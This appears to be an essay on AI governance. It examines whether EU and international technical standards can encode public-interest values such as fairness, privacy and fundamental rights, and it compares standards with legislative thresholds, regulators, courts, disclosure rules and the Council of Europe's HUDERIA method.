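The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. If a claimant shows that a product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question, the court must presume it was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this. Departing from a voluntary standard does not trigger the presumption by itself. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it might help someone injured by a faulty care-home assistant. It would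 not help a tenant who lost only a month's rent support, or a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool.

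## Whether technical standards can carry public-interest values

A public-interest value, such as non-discrimination, privacy or the right to contest a decision, is something owed to the people a system affects, whether or not the system's buyer wants it. Technical standards can carry such a value when people can measure it or turn it into a procedure. They work badly when somebody has to weigh one person's rights against another's, and they are the wrong way to decide whether a system should exist.

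The European Union relies on standards to put public-interest values into practice. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that engineers need requirements, test methods and documents that others can audit and reproduce. Critics doubt that a committee can translate values into standards without losing those values or exceeding its authority.

### The sceptical argument

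The critics' case has four premises:

1. An auditor can use a criterion only if it is specific enough for two competent auditors to agree on the result.
2. People disagree about public-interest values, and what a value demands depends on the situation.
3. A standard on such a value must therefore either stay vague or settle the disagreement itself.
4. Standards committees have no mandate to settle it.

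If all four are true, a standard on fairness is either useless to an auditor or illegitimate.

### What auditors have to agree on

The first premise follows from the purpose of an audit. The two auditors of the warehouse hiring tool reached opposite results because nobody had set the measure in advance, so the firm could have chosen the auditor who passed the tool.

Auditors have to agree on whether a system meets a criterion, but they can disagree about the value behind it. Suppose a criterion for a police face recognition camera reads, "The police shall not switch on the camera until a judge has authorised its use in writing." An auditor who dislikes surveillance and one who favours it would still agree on whether a dated authorisation exists. The judge makes the contested decision, and the auditor only checks that the authorisation came before the camera was switched on.

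### How contested the values are

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) examines human dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good as examples of public-interest values. To test a system for risks to any of these, somebody has to choose a definition, decide how to measure harm, weigh conflicting values and set an acceptable level of risk. Existing laws on equality and data protection give limited help. They often leave room for interpretation because a judge will apply them to a particular case afterwards, so they are hard to convert into general rules for use beforehand.

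What a public value such as human dignity requires can vary by country. The authorities in Bonn banned a game in which players shot at one another with laser guns, because they thought that playing at killing offended human dignity. The operator used British equipment, and the game was lawful in Britain. In *Omega Spielhallen* (2004), the EU Court of Justice accepted the German ban without requiring other countries to share Germany's view. A single European standard on dignity in games would have been wrong in one country or the other. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) cites the ruling as an example of how the court has brought fundamental rights into market law case by case.

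The difficulty is greater at the international level. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, consider whether human rights agreements could be a common basis for standards, but recognise that societies prioritise rights differently. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, report that SC 42 had 51 participating members in late 2025. Its members include the national standards bodies of the United States, China and Saudi Arabia.

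Even a formula can hide a choice between values. NIST has published several measures of how equally face recognition software treats different groups. Some compare the best-served and worst-served groups, while others use an average. Suppose one product fails to recognise 1% of people in each of four groups and 6% in a fifth, while another fails to recognise 2% in all five. Both average 2%, so the average doesn't show the first product's higher failure rate in the fifth group.

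Comparing false match rates between the best-served and worst-served groups would reveal a disparity, but the ratio can be unstable. If the software makes one false match in the best-served group and 20 in an equally large worst-served group, the ratio is 20. One more false match in the best-served group, perhaps by chance, cuts it to 10. A committee that chooses between this ratio and another measure is deciding how much the worst-served group should count, even if it discusses only statistics.

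The second premise is still too broad. Nobody needs a theory of justice to see that a hiring tool that rejects every woman discriminates. People argue about smaller gaps between groups, possible justifications and what to do when two rights conflict. A standard can deal with the clear cases even if it leaves the others open.

### Staying vague or settling the dispute

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, describe the choice in the third premise. A European standard on bias could be too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values it has to cover. They find that the documents on bias already available from CEN and CENELEC, one of them an adopted ISO/IEC specification, avoid directly addressing the nature of bias.

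The way the EU plans its standards makes this harder. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across all sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also wants those requirements to be concrete and verifiable. An accuracy rule for all high-risk systems has to cover both hiring tools and exam-marking systems, so it can hardly specify an error rate. More specific documents might help, and JTC 21 is working on technical reports about accuracy in computer vision and language tasks.

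The premise also overlooks that a standard can be precise about procedure and leave the disputed question to someone else, as in the example of the judge's authorisation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that Europe's accuracy standards will take this form because standards committees usually avoid hard questions about values.

However, if the standard leaves a question open without specifying who must answer it, the provider answers it first and the authorities can object only later. For example, a supplier that is allowed to choose its own error limit for answers in Somali settles a question of fairness without giving its tenants a say. The third option therefore works only if the standard or the law names a suitable person to decide.

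### Whether committees have a mandate

SC 42 has little if any public mandate to decide what fairness means, because no legislature asked it to. CEN and CENELEC have more of one. The European Commission's 2023 request told them to write AI standards that minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission has to accept the results before they gain legal effect. Since a 2022 amendment to EU law, only representatives of national standards bodies may take decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The Commission had worried that some multinationals had too many votes, especially in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

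It is unclear whether a request to write standards also authorises standards bodies to decide how much discrimination is tolerable. Hennessy and Mügge regard the acceptable level of bias as a fundamental ethical question beyond these bodies' technical expertise. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, warns that the AI Act's use of standards and conformity assessment risks relying too heavily on private governance, at the expense of democratic oversight and the protection of rights.

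Delegating decisions to experts can be compatible with democracy. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* cites central banking as a precedent and proposes testing whether standards bodies are free from undue influence by interested parties, use sound reasoning and inclusive expertise, and appropriately balance technical authority with democratic accountability. The paper finds serious shortcomings in the EU's approach to AI standards, partly because company representatives hold more than half the seats on the responsible committee.

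A committee could do better on the first two tests by publishing its members' employers and recruiting more experts on rights. The third test is harder to meet because the public cannot find out who wrote a disputed clause in an AI standard, whereas the president of the European Central Bank regularly answers questions from the European Parliament. The fourth premise therefore holds for deciding how much harm is acceptable, but not for most of the technical work that a fairness standard also needs.

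### Why a rights violation may need a judge

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards cannot be used to certify compliance with fundamental rights, because a judge must decide case by case whether a violation has occurred.

A product safety standard can state the temperature a door must withstand, and laboratories can repeat the test. Such limits are hard to set for AI systems, because their behavior varies with the data and the setting. A limit for fairness also raises a legal objection, since it would amount to a permitted level of discrimination. A company that met the limit could call its system "fair enough" and stop trying to improve it.

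Gornet and Maxwell also expect the public to misread the CE mark, which high-risk AI systems must carry. Consumers in Europe know the mark from toys and electrical goods and often take it for a guarantee of quality, although manufacturers put it on themselves without prior EU approval. Breast implants with serious defects carried the mark. People could similarly assume that a hiring tool with a CE mark respects their rights.

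They would still allow standards to define measures, provide a common vocabulary and describe how to manage risks or assess effects on rights. A fairness standard could list several measures and how to calculate each, but it should not specify which measure suits a given use, how large a gap is tolerable or how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

Their argument is convincing for certificates that claim to prove compliance with rights. Suppose the warehouse firm rejects applicants who have taken a career break. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A judge would have to hear why the firm needs the rule and whether a less harmful one would work, which an auditor could not determine from a list of error rates.

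Safety standards differ less from standards for other public-interest values than they first appear to. Setting a fire-resistance limit also means accepting that some people will die in fires, and a certified product can still be unsafe in a particular building. Evidence of a violation is also easier to find than proof of compliance. If an auditor finds that a tool rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men, a regulator should investigate, even if only a court can decide whether the disparity is unlawful.

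Ho-Dac, who advises the French standards body as a volunteer expert, reaches a more favourable conclusion. Many of the dangers of high-risk AI are to fundamental rights, so in her view a standard on reducing those dangers has to take rights into account. She thinks engineers would also learn what the rights involve by applying such a standard. The two positions are compatible in practice if the standard sets out what engineers should examine and nobody presents the certificate as a legal verdict.

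### How to build a system and whether to use it

Another objection is that standards cover how to build and run a system, but the main question may be whether anyone should use it. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the values.

Suppose a city puts a face recognition camera on the street outside a drug treatment clinic so that police can find people with unpaid fines. The software makes very few mistakes and is equally accurate for every ethnic group. The police protect the data well, keep complete logs and have two officers check each match. An auditor could pass the system on all of these points.

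Better software would make the camera more harmful. If 50 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have unpaid fines, a system that recognises 60% of faces would identify about 30 of them, and one that recognises 98% would identify 49. As word spreads, patients may stop coming, including those who owe nothing. Accuracy and bias tests would not measure how many patients stay away.

Standards can address this question, so the objection goes too far if it claims they never do. Under one outcome in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation determines whether the development or deployment of a system should proceed. A standard could turn this into a requirement to consider other ways of collecting the fines and to record why the city rejected them. But the city that wants the camera would still make the decision, and the auditor could fail it only for skipping these steps, so someone other than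 the city needs the power to reject the camera.

### Values that standards already carry

Defenders of standards point out that engineers have long written values into them, such as safety and the ability of disabled people to use a website. For example, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, at the level most laws use, generally require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Two auditors can measure this ratio and get the same answer, and meeting the requirement helps people with poor eyesight even if the website's owner doesn't care about them.

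The accessibility rule on text contrast shows that standards can deal with more than technical performance. But it works because the harm is well understood and almost nobody has an interest in unreadable text. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, studied standards in more established sectors and concluded that it is difficult to write precise standards for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other non-physical harms. Accessibility also has limits as a model, since a website can meet every contrast rule and still have a form that a blind person cannot complete.

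The precedent is therefore strongest for parts of a value that resemble the contrast rule. A standard could require an AI assistant in a care home to delete recordings after 30 days, but such a rule would not show whether the home should record residents at all.

### Requiring that affected people be heard

Standards can also require an organisation to consult the people its system will affect, as IEEE 7000 does. This avoids having a committee in Geneva or Brussels decide what patients in one clinic should value. A testable version for the clinic camera might read:

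> At least 60 days before installing the camera, the city shall send its plan to the patients' representatives. It shall publish their written objections, with its reply to each, at least 14 days before installation.

An auditor could check the dates and count the replies. The publication rule would also give local newspapers and councillors time to react.

As with IEEE 7000, the city can hear objections and still install the camera. It may also be able to choose which representatives to consult, and people who fear the police are unlikely to attend a public meeting. Consultation protects the people affected much better if they can take an unresolved objection to a body with the power to stop the project. A standard can describe how to make such an appeal, but usually only a law or contract can give a body the power to decide it.

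### Disclosure by default

In 2024 Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed "ethical disclosure by default". As Gornet and Maxwell describe it, standards would provide measures that give users, regulators, judges and other interested people the information to evaluate whether a system respects rights in a particular setting. The standard would specify what to disclose, and those people would judge whether the result was acceptable.

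Such a standard could require the hiring tool's vendor to report the impact ratio, the error rates for each group and the definition of a qualified applicant. The vendor could no longer publish only the measure on which its tool looks best. The committee would not have to choose between demographic parity and equal opportunity, and a judge could use whichever figures the law made relevant.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) describes how voluntary disclosure of climate risk led to stronger rules. Companies' reports were inconsistent at first. Researchers measured the gaps in them, a common framework followed, and mandatory standards now include reporting based on that framework. The paper places AI at the start of this process. The AI Act requires notices to individuals and technical documentation for regulators, but companies do not have to report on the AI risks they face or create.

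Information helps only people who can act on it. A sign outside a clinic saying "Face recognition in use" would leave a patient to choose between being identified and going without treatment. Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) have the same problem. In Tech Policy Press' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now in Effect*, campaigners who work on deepfakes warn that a label "is not the same as protection". A label does little for someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

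*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), on the politics of AI testing, calls transparency a weak instrument but a necessary condition for stronger ones. It proposes that companies disclose how they designed and checked their tests, but not necessarily the live test questions. Disclosure by default is therefore a good minimum for any standard on fairness, if a regulator or court can act on the figures.

### A threshold from the legislature

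Elected politicians could also set the limit and leave a standards committee to describe how to measure compliance. The politicians would then answer for the limit, and the committee would do the technical work it is qualified to do.

The AI Act already contains one such number. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose AI model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. Models above this threshold are presumed to pose systemic risks and face additional duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts the threshold with matters that the Act leaves to standards.

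Somebody still has to define which operations count towards the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the main training run and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in later training, the model is below the threshold if only the main run counts and above it if both count. Whoever writes the counting rule could therefore decide whether the law's extra duties apply.

The most serious problem with dividing the work between parliament and a standards committee is that the committee's choice of measure could weaken a limit set by parliament. If parliament limited the gap between groups, the committee could make the limit easy to meet by choosing an average that hides the worst-served group. Parliament would need to fix the groups and the type of measure as well. The standard could then cover matters such as sample size, missing data and rounding.

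Gornet and Maxwell's objection to a permitted level of discrimination also applies when a parliament sets that level. The computing threshold avoids the objection because crossing it only triggers duties. A limit on gaps between groups could work the same way. An impact ratio below 0.80 would trigger an investigation of a hiring tool, but a ratio above 0.80 would not protect the employer from a claim. Companies would find this less convenient than a safe harbour, but they would have no reason to stop reducing the gap once they reached 0.80.

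### Which values suit a standard

The provisions below show how far a standard can go with different kinds of duty.

| Type of duty | Real provision | What a standard can supply | What others should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring gaps between groups | New York City's Local Law 144 requires impact ratios for hiring tools | Definitions, sampling rules and calculations | Which groups matter and how large a gap is acceptable |
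| Following a procedure | Articles 9 and 12 of the AI Act require risk management and logging | Most of the criterion, including steps, deadlines and records | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Balancing rights | Under Article 5(3) of the AI Act, police generally need prior authorisation for live face recognition in public places | A list of the facts and test results that the police must submit | Whether the use is necessary and proportionate |
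| Obeying a ban | Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation | Tests that help to detect a banned function | What to ban, and whether a doubtful case falls under the ban |

Standards are best suited to procedural duties, because an auditor can check whether someone did a required task by a certain date. Gaps between groups are the next best fit, since calculating a gap is a technical task, even though deciding how large a gap to allow is not.

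The AI Act requires a judge or an independent authority to make some decisions that involve balancing competing interests. For example, police who want to use live face recognition to search for a missing child must show that this is necessary and proportionate. A standard could help by requiring them to submit the software's error rates for children and an estimate of how many passers-by the camera would scan. The judge or authority would still have to weigh the child's safety against the scanning of those passers-by, which no formula could do.

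Standards add the least where the law bans a practice. Ho-Dac explains that the AI Act bans some practices because they violate fundamental rights outright, so careful engineering cannot make them acceptable. If police in the EU used the camera outside the clinic to match faces live and collect unpaid fines, the ban would apply even if they held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because collecting fines is not one of the permitted purposes.

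Most values combine different kinds of requirements. Privacy, for example, includes a procedural duty to delete recordings on time, but deciding whether to make them at all requires weighing competing interests. An auditor given "privacy" as a criterion should therefore divide it into its parts and report which ones the audit covered.

### Regulators and courts as alternatives

A regulator, rather than a committee, could write the criteria. In the EU, the Commission can already do this through common specifications. The public would then know whom to hold responsible, and the regulator could revise a limit without waiting for Parliament. But Gornet and Maxwell note that the Commission's technical limitations and staffing costs already prevent it from examining harmonised standards comprehensively. Writing the criteria would take even more expertise.

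Commission officials already monitor JTC 21's drafts, although the Commission formally has no say over their content once the standards bodies have accepted a request. One policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that knowledge and good arguments win in standard-setting, not political pressure. They warn that too much intervention could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. An openly political decision on the threshold before drafting starts would avoid some of this risk, because officials would have less reason to press for a particular threshold inside a technical committee.

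Courts are better suited to deciding individual cases. A judge can hear from the clinic's patients and the city, give public reasons and order the city to remove the camera. But somebody has to bring the case. Orwat and colleagues point out that people often cannot detect, prove or contest harm from an opaque AI system, and that this is a main reason to prevent harm in advance. A patient who stops treatment out of fear may never see a lawyer. Gornet and Maxwell are right that the final decision on rights belongs to a judge, but people need protection until then, and good records from an earlier audit would make the judge's work easier.

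### Rights impact assessments and HUDERIA

A rights impact assessment starts from the people a system could harm. The AI Act requires one from certain organisations, such as public bodies, that use high-risk systems. They must identify the people likely to be affected, the risks to them and the measures against those risks.

The most detailed public method comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's ministers approved the general method in February 2025 and the first set of supporting materials a year later. The method has four elements, which the table applies to the clinic camera.

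| Element | What the city would do | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Context-based risk analysis | Describe the camera's purpose and setting, and consider whether AI is an appropriate solution | Whether the city compared the camera with reminder letters before buying it |
| Stakeholder engagement | Ask patients, or people who can speak for them, about possible harm | Who took part, and whether the city recorded their objections |
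| Risk and impact assessment | Estimate how serious and how likely each harm is | What evidence supports the estimates |
| Mitigation plan | Reduce the harm, offer remedies and review the plan later | Whether the measures are in place and people can use the remedies |

HUDERIA defines severity by how serious the harm is, how many and what kind of people it affects, and whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose the city expects 2% of the 1,000 patients, or 20 people, to stop treatment. Some could die, so the harm would be severe despite the small number. An ordinary risk register that counted only the cost to the city might rank this harm below a broken camera.

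The method is also one of the few that start with the decision whether to use AI at all. It recommends a team with both technical and non-technical members, and the Council of Europe designed it to work alongside documents from ISO, IEC, IEEE and NIST. An auditor could use it to plan questions about people's rights and use an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to check whether the city acted on the answers.

But HUDERIA is not legally binding. Users can change the order of the elements or leave some out, so nobody can fail it unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The city would also do its own assessment and could conclude that recovering the fines is worth losing 20 patients. Using the method would make that judgement visible but would not stop the city from acting on it.

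Human rights organisations can have problems with participation too. CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) recounts how governments excluded civil society groups from drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention, reportedly at the request of the United States. The Council of Europe also produced HUDERIA, which supports the convention, so its focus on rights does not by itself show that affected people helped write HUDERIA.

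### Funded seats for civil society

The remaining option is to keep the committees but pay more people to represent the public on them. A patients' group with a paid expert could have asked early whether "risk" includes people who avoid a clinic. It could also propose a requirement that engineers from large companies had not considered. The EU already funds some groups to do this in Europe, but international committees can turn them away. Hennessy and Mügge report that some ISO and IEC committees refused the environmental group ECOS, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards when they asked to take part.

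Funding public-interest experts to take part would improve the wording of standards and help expose weak clauses. It would not give the committee authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, and the presence of a few such experts could make that decision look more democratic than it was. The Ada Lovelace Institute supports wider participation but doubts that the AI Act or its standards will answer the political questions the Act raises, and it also wants policymakers to explore new institutions.

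The consumer organisation ANEC has advised against using harmonised standards to define or apply fundamental rights, even though it would be one of the main beneficiaries of more funding and so has an interest in giving the committees more to decide. A paid committee seat is most useful for work that ANEC does consider suitable for standards, such as checking that a test includes the consumers most likely to be harmed.
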